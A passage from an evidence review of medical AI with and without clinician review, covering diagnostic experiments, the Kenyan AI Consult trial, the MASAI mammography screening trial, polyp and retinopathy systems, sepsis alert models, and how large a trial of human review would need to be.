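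Having the physician go first could also make the AI's opinion less independent, because physicians pasted their answers into the system and it sometimes failed to disregard them as instructed. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each arrangement. The AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. A physician might therefore take the AI's agreement as independent support when it partly reflects her own opinion. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives hers.

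In October 2026, Sánchez still described the first of these trials as the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, and concluded that AI had not improved physicians' performance at it. Everett and colleagues' trial is a counterexample, as is the earliest Pakistani trial, in which a chatbot helped physicians considerably.

### Rare diseases and X-rays

Newer AI systems can be much further ahead of physicians, especially on unfamiliar diseases. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a system of the same name that combines the reasoning of several language models. The test included 23 physicians from ten hospitals, 371 patients with rare diseases and 916 without. Success on a rare case meant correctly suspecting a rare disease, diagnosing it, choosing a treatment and predicting the outcome. Physicians alone succeeded in 0.8% of the rare cases, physicians with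 RareLens in 10.0% and RareLens alone in 21.3%.

Requiring success at every stage makes the differences look larger than they are at any one stage. At the first stage, physicians alone suspected a rare disease in 37% of the patients who had one, physicians with RareLens in 57%, and RareLens alone in 78%. With assistance, physicians corrected about half of their errors at this stage but changed 7% of their right answers to wrong ones. They had recorded an opinion before they saw the system's, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this may have made them reluctant to change their minds.

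Some of that reluctance would be sensible in an ordinary clinic. Over a quarter of the patients in this test had a rare disease, compared with about 5% of the general population. In RareLens's own earlier test, which also had many rare cases, 82% of its alarms were correct. But if 50 of 1,000 patients had a rare disease, it would correctly flag 39 of them and raise about 62 false alarms, so most of its alarms would be wrong. A physician used to those odds will doubt alarms more than is warranted in this test.

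*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard on an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI distinguished sick patients from healthy ones better than 78% of the radiologists did, yet its help didn't improve their accuracy on average. Rajpurkar attributed this to the radiologists giving its output too little weight. The AI's advice helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

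There are exceptions where the combination did better than either clinicians or AI alone, but they need careful reading. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, senior doctors looking for a missing brain structure were right 96.8% of the time, the AI 97% and the combination 98.1%. A formula averaged each doctor's confidence score with the AI's, so the doctors did not review the AI's output. The AI's 97% covers several sets of images while the combination's 98.1% comes from one, so the one-point lead may be an artefact of that difference.

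### Screening patients for cancer trials

In a trial led from Emory University, research staff read cancer patients' medical records to decide who might qualify for clinical trials. Ravi Parikh, whose laboratory ran the study, reports in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that staff were right 76% of the time with AI and 71% without it. They took about 37 minutes per record either way. Parikh thinks staff using AI spent less time looking for information and more time checking the AI.

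The benefit depended heavily on what the staff were looking for. Accuracy rose from 81% to 91% for biomarkers, which are measurable features of a tumour that indicate which drugs might work. It fell for ECOG performance status, a rating of how well a patient copes with daily activities.

Because the researchers also knew how the AI performed alone, they could identify two problems. Where the AI was badly wrong, staff who used it did worse than staff without it. Where the AI was right but staff were sceptical, those who used it did better than staff without it, but no better than the AI alone. One fix for both would be to divide the work by criterion, with staff accepting the AI's answer on biomarkers but judging performance status before they see any AI output. This would work only if the AI's strengths were consistent across different hospitals' records, which a single trial can't establish.

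### AI against physicians, with no combined arm

Microsoft's diagnostic system has produced some of the largest gaps between AI and physicians. Margondai and colleagues discuss a 2025 preprint in which it diagnosed between 80% and 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. They object that the cases were unusually extreme and that the physicians were generalists who had to work without search engines or advice from colleagues.

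The study that Microsoft published in Science in October 2026 answers part of this objection. Physicians could use reference materials, and the test included more typical emergency cases. Both the physicians and the AI had to ask questions and order tests instead of receiving a finished summary. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reports that the AI was right 83% of the time on the very hard cases and the physicians 36%. On the emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

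No physicians worked with the AI in this comparison, so it can't show whether a reviewer would raise or lower the AI's 83% score, but the two scores do show how hard it would be to improve on the AI. If the physicians' errors were unrelated to the AI's, the AI alone would be right in about 53 of every 100 very hard cases, and the physician alone in about six. A physician who caught all six of those AI errors would improve accuracy only if she wrongly rejected the AI's answer in at most five of the 53 cases. If physicians and the AI tend to get the same cases wrong, she would have fewer than six errors to catch.

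A physician working with the AI might still do better than this suggests, because recognising a correct diagnosis is often easier than thinking of it. She may immediately accept a rare infection she would never have considered when the AI points to the test result. But a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis can also sound right. Only an experimental arm in which physicians use the AI could settle which effect is larger. It could also show whether physicians catch the errors that would hurt patients most, which an accuracy score does not measure.

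A natural version of that experiment would have the AI interview the patient and draft a diagnosis and plan, which a physician would correct before anything reached the patient. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which collaboration improved diagnosis when the AI first gathered and organised the information and a clinician then reviewed the result. With this design, researchers can easily measure what the reviewer adds by scoring both the AI's draft and the released version of the same consultation.

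However, the reviewer in this arrangement checks the plan against a transcript that covers only what the AI asked. If the AI never asked about a family history of thyroid cancer, for example, the plan may look sound despite the omission. A fair test would therefore let some reviewers speak to the patient and measure how often that changed the decision.

### Two readings of the results

One interpretation of these experiments is that a strong AI makes more accurate decisions alone than with a clinician. The other is that written cases leave out much of what clinicians contribute, so the AI's advantage would shrink or disappear with real patients.

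There are good reasons to favor the second reading. Before anyone can write a case, a clinician has to interview the patient, examine her and decide which of her complaints matter. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn that their diagnostic trial does not support letting AI diagnose without a physician. Everett and colleagues add that language models have probably learned from many texts laid out like these cases, which may inflate their results.

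The management trial's report gives an example of what may be missing. A patient in hospital has a two-centimetre lump in the upper part of a lung, which is quite likely to be cancer. An immediate biopsy might be right if she is unlikely to return for an appointment, a scan if she fears invasive procedures, and repeated imaging if she doesn't have long to live. The doctor at the bedside may know which of these is true without having written it down.

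But physicians with AI and the AI alone had the same written case in the same experiment, so missing information can't explain why the physicians scored lower. The objection is relevant to how well the AI would do in a clinic, where it might have less information. It isn't a reason to think that physicians who reject correct advice about a written case would accept it with the patient in the room.

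The rare-disease test and the chest X-ray experiment support the first reading, since people in both had the AI's output in front of them and made too little use of it. The GPT-4 trials fit it less well. In the first, much of the gap may have come from physicians who never obtained the AI's best answer, and in the other two, physicians with AI did nearly as well as the AI alone. How much accuracy is lost when people review AI output seems to depend on how the AI presents its answer and how much more accurate it is than they are, so no single figure from these trials describes human review in general.

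Both readings could be right about the same clinic. Suppose the AI recommends an immediate biopsy of a lump, but the doctor knows that the patient is frail and doesn't want one. She can improve the decision by telling the AI this and asking it to reconsider, as Everett and colleagues' system allowed, or by overriding the recommendation. A hospital that allows only overrides benefits from her knowledge, but she may also reject correct advice without knowing anything the AI doesn't. If the hospital asked her to record any fact the AI lacked whenever she overrode it, it could compare the outcomes of overrides with and without such a fact.

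## Trials with real patients

Trials in working clinics can test what written cases leave out, including whether patients end up healthier, but they are rare. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised at least 1,357 AI devices, of which only 34 had links to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three of them by outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

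Like the experiments, trials that randomly give some doctors an AI show only what the AI adds to the doctors. To learn what the doctors add, researchers would have to use the AI for every patient and randomly choose which patients also get a doctor who reviews its output, which almost nobody has done.

### An AI that checks the clinician

Many patients in Kenya see a clinical officer rather than a physician. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. The tool reverses the usual order of review by having the AI check the officer's work. The officer writes notes on the patient, GPT-4o reads them in the background, and a green, yellow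 or red signal shows whether it has found a problem. The officer can follow the advice, adapt it or ignore it.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. Then a yellow box prompted her to check his heart because it was beating too fast. She heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

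The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and research staff phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or was harmed, for example by a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases were failures, without knowing which officers had the AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. But after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77). The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show that the AI helped.

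The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups attended different clinics. Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers, not patients, and with only about six officers per clinic, some clinics ended up with far more AI patients than others. One clinic treated 23% of all the AI patients and 9% of the rest, while another treated 2% of the AI patients and 13% of the rest. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most patients had the AI, the AI will look worse than it is. These invented figures show how:

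| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The AI did better in each clinic, but its overall result was worse only because most of its patients were at the clinic with sicker people. The adjusted figure is a better estimate because it mostly compares patients at the same clinic. It is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, and the range runs from 13 fewer to one more.

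Agweyu and colleagues' estimates favored the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than 14 separate confirmations would be, because there were only about 12 failures per clinic and the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

The AI clearly improved what officers wrote down. The family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the AI. These ratings are weaker evidence of better care than Agweyu and colleagues take them to be, because the tool points out gaps in the notes and officers could copy its suggestions into the record. There was no clear difference on measures closer to what the patient received, such as correct use of antibiotics or starting treatment for high blood pressure.

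### What officers did with red alerts

Every patient in the Kenyan trial saw an officer, so the trial can't show how the AI would have done alone. It does include some of the best evidence from real care on what happens when a clinician and an AI disagree. A red alert appears when the AI thinks the officer's notes contain something seriously wrong. The panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice in each:

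| Panel's rating of the AI's advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

About 92% of the advice was therefore safe. The officers followed it fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged that the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was clinically justified in 284 cases and unjustified in the other 716 (71.6%).

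Under-reliance was the more common error, and it occurred on a larger scale than in most of the experiments with written cases. The officers departed from the advice, at least in part, in 805 of the 1,000 alerts. The panel judged 284 decisions justified, so at least 521 of the departures were unjustified. At most 82 of those 521 involved advice that the panel hadn't rated safe. In at least 439 alerts, therefore, an officer set aside some or all of a safe recommendation without a good clinical reason, in the panel's view. Only 42 recommendations were unsafe to any degree, so the officers could not have made up for this by catching the AI's errors.

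The true picture may be less bad. An officer may have had a reason that wasn't recorded in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. Where the advice was only "mostly" appropriate, following part of it may have been sensible. The panel also saw the AI's advice when it judged the officers, and a fluent recommendation can sway experts too. An unjustified decision doesn't necessarily harm anyone, since most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the officer does.

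Still, officers fully acted on only a fifth of the good advice when it mattered most, which may be one reason it had so little measurable effect on patients. Agweyu and colleagues also say that uneven use of the tool may have weakened its effect. Another trial could test this by requiring some officers to give a reason before dismissing a red alert.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

MASAI, the largest completed trial discussed here, randomly assigned 105,934 women in Swedish breast screening either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to a system in which an AI decided how many radiologists were needed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result.

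The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists in this group also had the AI's help in finding suspicious areas. The detection and workload figures below come from Sánchez:

| | Two radiologists, no AI | One or two radiologists, with AI |
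|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | – | 44.2% lower |

Interval cancers are those that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial used them as its main outcome because a system that finds more cancers at screening could still miss dangerous ones. It aimed to show that the AI-supported system would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The plausible range was from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met this goal.

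*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused trouble). The trial's results leave more room for doubt. The AI-supported system found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have been detected within two years without it. Some would have been found at the next screening, perhaps when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused trouble. The higher sensitivity doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because sensitivity is only the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses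 measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

In MASAI, the group with better results had much less human review, although the trial is sometimes cited as a success for AI with a human in the loop. If every reading counts equally towards the workload, a 44% cut means that nearly nine in ten mammograms had one reader instead of two. A second reading of a low-scoring mammogram apparently adds little once the first reader has the AI's help. This is an argument for concentrating radiologists' time on the mammograms most likely to show cancer.

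The trial did not test whether the remaining radiologist could also be removed, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. It also cannot show how much of the gain came from the sorting and how much from the AI's help with detection, because the two were always used together.

The retrospective study of different AI versions, which used Norwegian screening data, gives a rough idea of how many cancers would be missed without the last human reader. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. A hospital that let the AI clear every mammogram scoring below 10 would have missed the other 12.9%, about one in eight. With the newer version, that share fell by about half, to 6.5%.

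*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI acted as an independent third reader instead of sorting the mammograms. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any with a high enough AI score went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This approach found more cancers than standard double reading. It also keeps the AI from influencing the radiologists' first reading, but it doesn't reduce how much they have to read.

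A much larger trial, EDITH, began in England in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 screening sites (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, 2026) and last three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). If the results are good, some mammograms may need one radiologist instead of two. At least one will read every image throughout the trial, so EDITH won't test screening without a radiologist either.

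### Finding polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software watches the same video and marks anything that looks like one, and the doctor decides whether to act on each mark. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

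Sánchez describes two trials that tested this software in real examinations rather than on video clips, randomly assigning patients to colonoscopy with or without it. The detection rate was much higher with the software in both trials. It was 54.8% versus 40.4% in the trial with 685 patients, and 29.1% versus 20.3% in the trial with 1,058 patients.

Neither trial measured how many patients later developed bowel cancer or died of it, which would take many years and far more patients. The gain in the first trial was concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres, most of which never become cancer, so finding adenomas in a third more patients doesn't mean that a third more cancers were prevented. One study suggests that doctors who use the software every day get worse at finding adenomas without it, but trials that follow one examination per patient can't show whether this happens.

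Researchers can't sensibly test the AI without a doctor for polyp detection, because the software can't steer the camera. They have tried leaving out the doctor's opinion at the next step, which is deciding what kind of polyp the camera has found.

### Taking the reviewer away

The best-known medical AI that works without human review screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. In the trial Sánchez describes, it assessed 900 people, and no specialist checked its readings at the point of care. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, meeting targets set in advance with the FDA.

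The trial compared the AI's output with a reference diagnosis and had no second group in which a specialist reviewed that output. It therefore shows that the system met a standard alone, but not whether a reviewer would have improved on it. If the system screened 1,000 people, 100 of whom had the disease, it would detect 87 of them, miss 13 and raise about 84 false alarms. An eye specialist who then saw everyone it flagged could correct the false alarms, but nobody would look again at the 13 people it missed. A reviewer of the AI's output would be useful if she found enough of those 13 without sending too many healthy people for further tests.

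A trial in Montreal, reported by Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues (2024) in *Comparing endoscopist diagnosis of colorectal polyps assisted by artificial intelligence*, comes closest to the missing comparison. It studied tiny polyps, which laboratories normally examine after removal. If a doctor or an AI could identify them reliably by sight, the doctor could throw them away untested or leave the harmless ones in place. The researchers randomly assigned 467 patients to be diagnosed either by the AI alone or by an endoscopist who had seen the AI's answer, the group they called "Human in the Loop". They then compared each diagnosis with the laboratory's.

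*Autonomous artificial intelligence versus AI assisted human optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (2024) gives the later figures:

| | AI alone | Endoscopist with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 77.2% | 72.1% |
| Adenomas correctly identified | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Other polyps correctly identified as not adenomas | 64.4% | 63.8% |
| Follow-up interval matched the laboratory-based one | 91.5% | 82.1% |

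The five-point difference in correct diagnoses could easily be due to chance, as there were only 337 polyps. The two groups' results were almost identical on the most important question, whether a polyp is an adenoma, so the endoscopists' review seems to have made no difference there.

Only the difference in follow-up intervals, the time until a patient's next colonoscopy, was statistically significant. Rex, in *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, considers it an artefact. Endoscopists could label a polyp a sessile serrated lesion, but the AI never used that label. Nobody can yet reliably tell a sessile serrated lesion this small from a harmless polyp by sight, and the endoscopists' guesses brought some patients back too soon. Rex is right that this doesn't show the AI to be a better diagnostician. But letting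 reviewers depart from the AI also lets them attempt distinctions they can't make reliably, so the extra errors are a real drawback of this kind of review.

Djinbachian and colleagues conclude that doctors could adopt these shortcuts without needing an endoscopist's diagnosis. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* objects that matching a mediocre comparator doesn't make the AI safe. The comparator was mediocre, since more than a quarter of the assisted diagnoses were wrong. Both positions can be true, because the AI may not be good enough to replace the laboratory and an endoscopist's review may do nothing to fix that.

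The trial also did not measure patient outcomes. An endoscopist carried out the examination in both groups, and the researchers judged each diagnosis by the laboratory's result.

In a trial in western China, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot alone, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it. The chatbot asked patients about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist they were about to see. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used it alone, 3.17 minutes when staff had helped and 4.41 minutes without it. Doctors' and patients' ratings were also about the same whether or not staff helped patients use the chatbot.

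Tao and colleagues showed that patients can use the chatbot without assistance. Their conclusion that it can operate autonomously goes further than this, because the staff were there to help patients use the chatbot, not to check its reports, and a specialist saw every patient in all three groups.

Researchers who let AI talk to patients usually treat supervision as a fixed safety measure, so they don't test it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) lists several examples. A physician must rate each reply from Alan Health's chatbot within 15 minutes, and staff monitor every response from the mental health chatbot Therabot. This is a reasonable way to protect participants, but it means that each successful study adds to the evidence for supervised AI without showing whether the supervision had any effect.

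### How large the missing trial would be

To measure what clinician review adds, researchers could run a trial that randomly assigns patients to two equal groups and uses the same AI for both. In one group, the AI's decision would take effect directly. In the other, a clinician would have to accept, change or reject it first. Researchers would then compare the patients' outcomes. Adding a third group, whose clinicians work without AI, would let researchers measure what the AI adds as well.

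Size is the main practical obstacle. For a trial with two equal groups and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the usual formula is:

patients per group ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here *p* and *q* are the rates of treatment failure in the two groups. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients. With the 2% failure rate of the Kenyan clinics, the formula gives these totals:

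| Failure rates in the two groups | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| 2.0% and 1.0% | 4,600 |
| 2.0% and 1.5% | 21,600 |
| 2.0% and 1.8% | 146,000 |
| 2.0% and 1.9% | 600,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect the difference in the first row. They aimed for 9,000 patients instead of 4,600, partly because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results and some patients drop out. But halving treatment failures was a very optimistic target. One of the researchers says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many of the conditions treated in primary care get better by themselves. Even much better reasoning may therefore change few outcomes. Another researcher, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, which is close to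 the number in the third row.

A reviewer's effect is likely to be even smaller, because she changes nothing when she agrees with the AI. Suppose she overrides it for 100 of every 1,000 patients and is right 60 times and wrong 40 times. That would be a better record than doctors had in most of the experiments where the AI was stronger than they were. On balance, 20 more patients would get the right decision. If one wrong decision in 20 leads to treatment failure, she prevents one failure per 1,000 patients on balance. This is the difference in the last row, and a trial would need 600,000 patients to detect it.

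A hospital might instead try to show that dropping the reviewer does at most a little harm, as MASAI did for the second reader, but that isn't much easier. MASAI met its 20% limit only because the AI-supported group had fewer interval cancers. With equal numbers in both groups, the plausible range would have extended to about 35% more interval cancers with AI support, and the trial would have failed. Researchers who expected equal numbers would need to enrol around half a million women, possibly more. EDITH is large enough, so trials of this size are possible when the patients are coming for screening anyway.

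A smaller trial could randomise only the disagreements. The clinician reviews every case, and whenever she wants to override the AI, whose decision takes effect is chosen at random. In the example above, the AI would be wrong in 60 of every 100 disagreements and the clinician in 40, adding three treatment failures in the AI group and two in the clinician group. If another 1.5% of patients fail treatment for unrelated reasons, the failure rates would be 4.5% and 3.5%. About 12,000 disagreements would be enough, so the trial would need 120,000 patients instead of 600,000.

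Randomized trials of human review are difficult because a doctor who thinks the AI is about to harm a patient can't leave the decision to intervene to chance. A second doctor could exclude dangerous cases from randomization, but review may help most in those cases, so the trial would probably underestimate its benefit.

Trials would be easier to start where mistakes do little harm and the outcome is common. Utah's acne pilot ends advance review for everyone after the first 100 patients. The state could instead have a physician check a random half of the later prescriptions before they reach the pharmacy, and compare how many patients' skin improves in each group. If 60% of patients improved with the check and 57% without it, about 8,500 patients would be enough to detect the difference.

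## Studies of systems in everyday use

Few AI systems have been through trials, so most of the evidence about them comes from hospital records. These records show how many alerts staff received, whether they opened a tool, and what they wrote before and after reading its advice. They provide much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the AI or without the reviewer.

### The Epic sepsis model

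In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software to US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly install such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

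Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on adults admitted between December 2018 and October 2019. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the area under the curve was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. This means that, given a random patient who developed sepsis and a random patient who didn't, the model would give the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a perfect model 100%.

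About 7% of the hospital stays involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. In 1,000 stays, that means 180 alerts, of which about 23 were for patients with sepsis, while another 47 patients with sepsis got no alert. Doctors had already spotted most of the 23. The model caught only 7% of the patients with sepsis, or about five in 1,000 stays, whom clinicians had missed. Staff therefore had to deal with roughly 36 alerts for each of these additional patients.

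A doctor on the ward could easily have failed to notice the patients the model missed, since there was no alert for her to question. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which Wong and colleagues list among the likely reasons for its poor performance. A doctor who suspected an infection and ordered antibiotics could raise the patient's score herself, and any alert that followed would look like independent support for her suspicion.

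Epic and the Michigan researchers also disagreed about what to count as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which don't show precisely enough when the illness began. Timing matters because an alert is of little use once treatment has started. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models, not just the sepsis model, did worse in outside tests than in the company's own, and that their accuracy varied greatly between hospitals.

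### A better model with many false alarms

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients.

This is an improvement, but most alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert went on to develop sepsis. Staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

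Even the 60% figure overstates how often the new model gives a timely warning. The model can't produce a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The model therefore gave a timely warning for about 42% of the hospital's sepsis patients, and reviewing alerts more carefully would not have helped the rest.

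Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much a model's measured accuracy depends on the way researchers count its scores. The model they studied produces a new score every 15 minutes. In 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, its area under the curve was 0.86 when they used each stay's highest score, but 0.62 when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. On the hourly measure, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figure is closer to what nurses experience, because they have to respond to each alert as it comes. These hospitals had not trained the model on their own patients, which probably explains part of the poor result.

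Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the area under the curve dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. Their explanation is that patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early on, which then mutes the later, correctly timed alert. A hospital that silences repeat alerts to make its reviewers' workload bearable can easily remove the warnings they most need.

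Testing a model while staff are acting on its alerts can also inflate its measured accuracy. Both studies count a patient as septic only if, among other things, a doctor ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient may then count as a correctly predicted case. Wong and colleagues think this had little effect, because the rate of sepsis didn't change when the new model was introduced. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem because their hospitals ran the model without showing anyone its scores.

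As of August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues did not study whether either version saves lives.

### TREWS and the patients whose doctors responded quickly

The evidence on patient outcomes is more encouraging for another sepsis system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). A clinician who receives a TREWS alert assesses the patient and confirms or dismisses the suspicion of sepsis. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covered 6,877 patients at five hospitals who had sepsis and triggered an alert before receiving antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower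 among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours.

Faster treatment may well have saved some of these patients. But nobody assigned the response times at random, and doctors may respond faster to patients who would have done better anyway. Suppose 1,000 patients have typical symptoms, such as a high fever, and 10% of them die. Another 1,000 have confusing symptoms, and 20% of them die. Speed makes no difference in this invented example:

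| | Confirmed promptly | Not confirmed promptly |
|---|---|---|
| Typical symptoms | 80 deaths among 800 | 20 deaths among 200 |
| Confusing symptoms | 80 deaths among 400 | 120 deaths among 600 |
| All patients | 160 of 1,200 (13.3%) | 140 of 800 (17.5%) |

The death rate is 4.2 points lower with a prompt response only because doctors recognized the typical cases sooner. Adams and colleagues could adjust for differences in the medical record, such as age and blood pressure, but not for how puzzling a patient looked or how busy the ward was. The comparison could also understate the benefit of a prompt response if doctors hurry to the sickest patients.

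Even if the whole difference were due to speed, one could infer little from it about the clinicians' judgement. Every patient in the comparison had sepsis, so confirming the alert was always right, and a doctor who confirmed every alert without thinking would have appeared to perform very well. To measure the value of clinicians' review, researchers would also have to count the patients without sepsis who avoided unnecessary antibiotics because of it.

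The contrast with Epic's first model suggests that a hospital needs both an accurate alert and a reliable way of acting on it. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* similarly distinguishes AI that hospitals build into their routines from AI that only sends alerts. One of its examples is a study of 6,848 US patients with pneumonia, in which the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with AI decision support.

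### When the clinician has to ask

In 2024, the clinics in the Kenyan randomized trial had used an earlier version of AI Consult that gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 258,106 visits to the 16 clinics over eight months. The share of visits in which a clinician used the tool rose from 4% to 47%. Clinicians rated about a third of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up.

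In interviews, clinicians said they first decided whether a case was familiar and often skipped the tool if it was. This saves time, but it means the AI can't correct a clinician who wrongly thinks a case is familiar. For example, a clinician who mistakes a child's heart defect for a cold wouldn't press the button to ask for the AI's advice. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians will ask for help too rarely. The version of the tool in the later trial read the notes without being asked.

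A thumbs-up was also a poor indicator of what clinicians did with the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had a panel of Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which the clinician had asked for the tool's most detailed advice.

| What the panel found | Visits |
|---|---|
| The advice led to no change in the clinician's notes | 917 of 1,469 (62%) |
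| The clinician's first notes raised a safety concern | 547 of 1,469 (37%) |
| The clinician then removed or reduced that risk after the AI's advice | 118 of 547 (22%) |
| The AI's response included harmful advice | 115 of 1,469 (8%) |
| That harmful advice appeared in the final notes, at least in part | 67 of 115 (58%) |

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. That would make human review worse than useless as a filter, but the two percentages measure different things. A clinician had to change her plan to benefit from helpful advice, but could often follow harmful advice without changing anything. When the researchers re-examined the cases in which they had rated the AI's advice most dangerous, they found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written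 down. In such a case, a clinician who ignored the AI completely would count as having followed its harmful advice.

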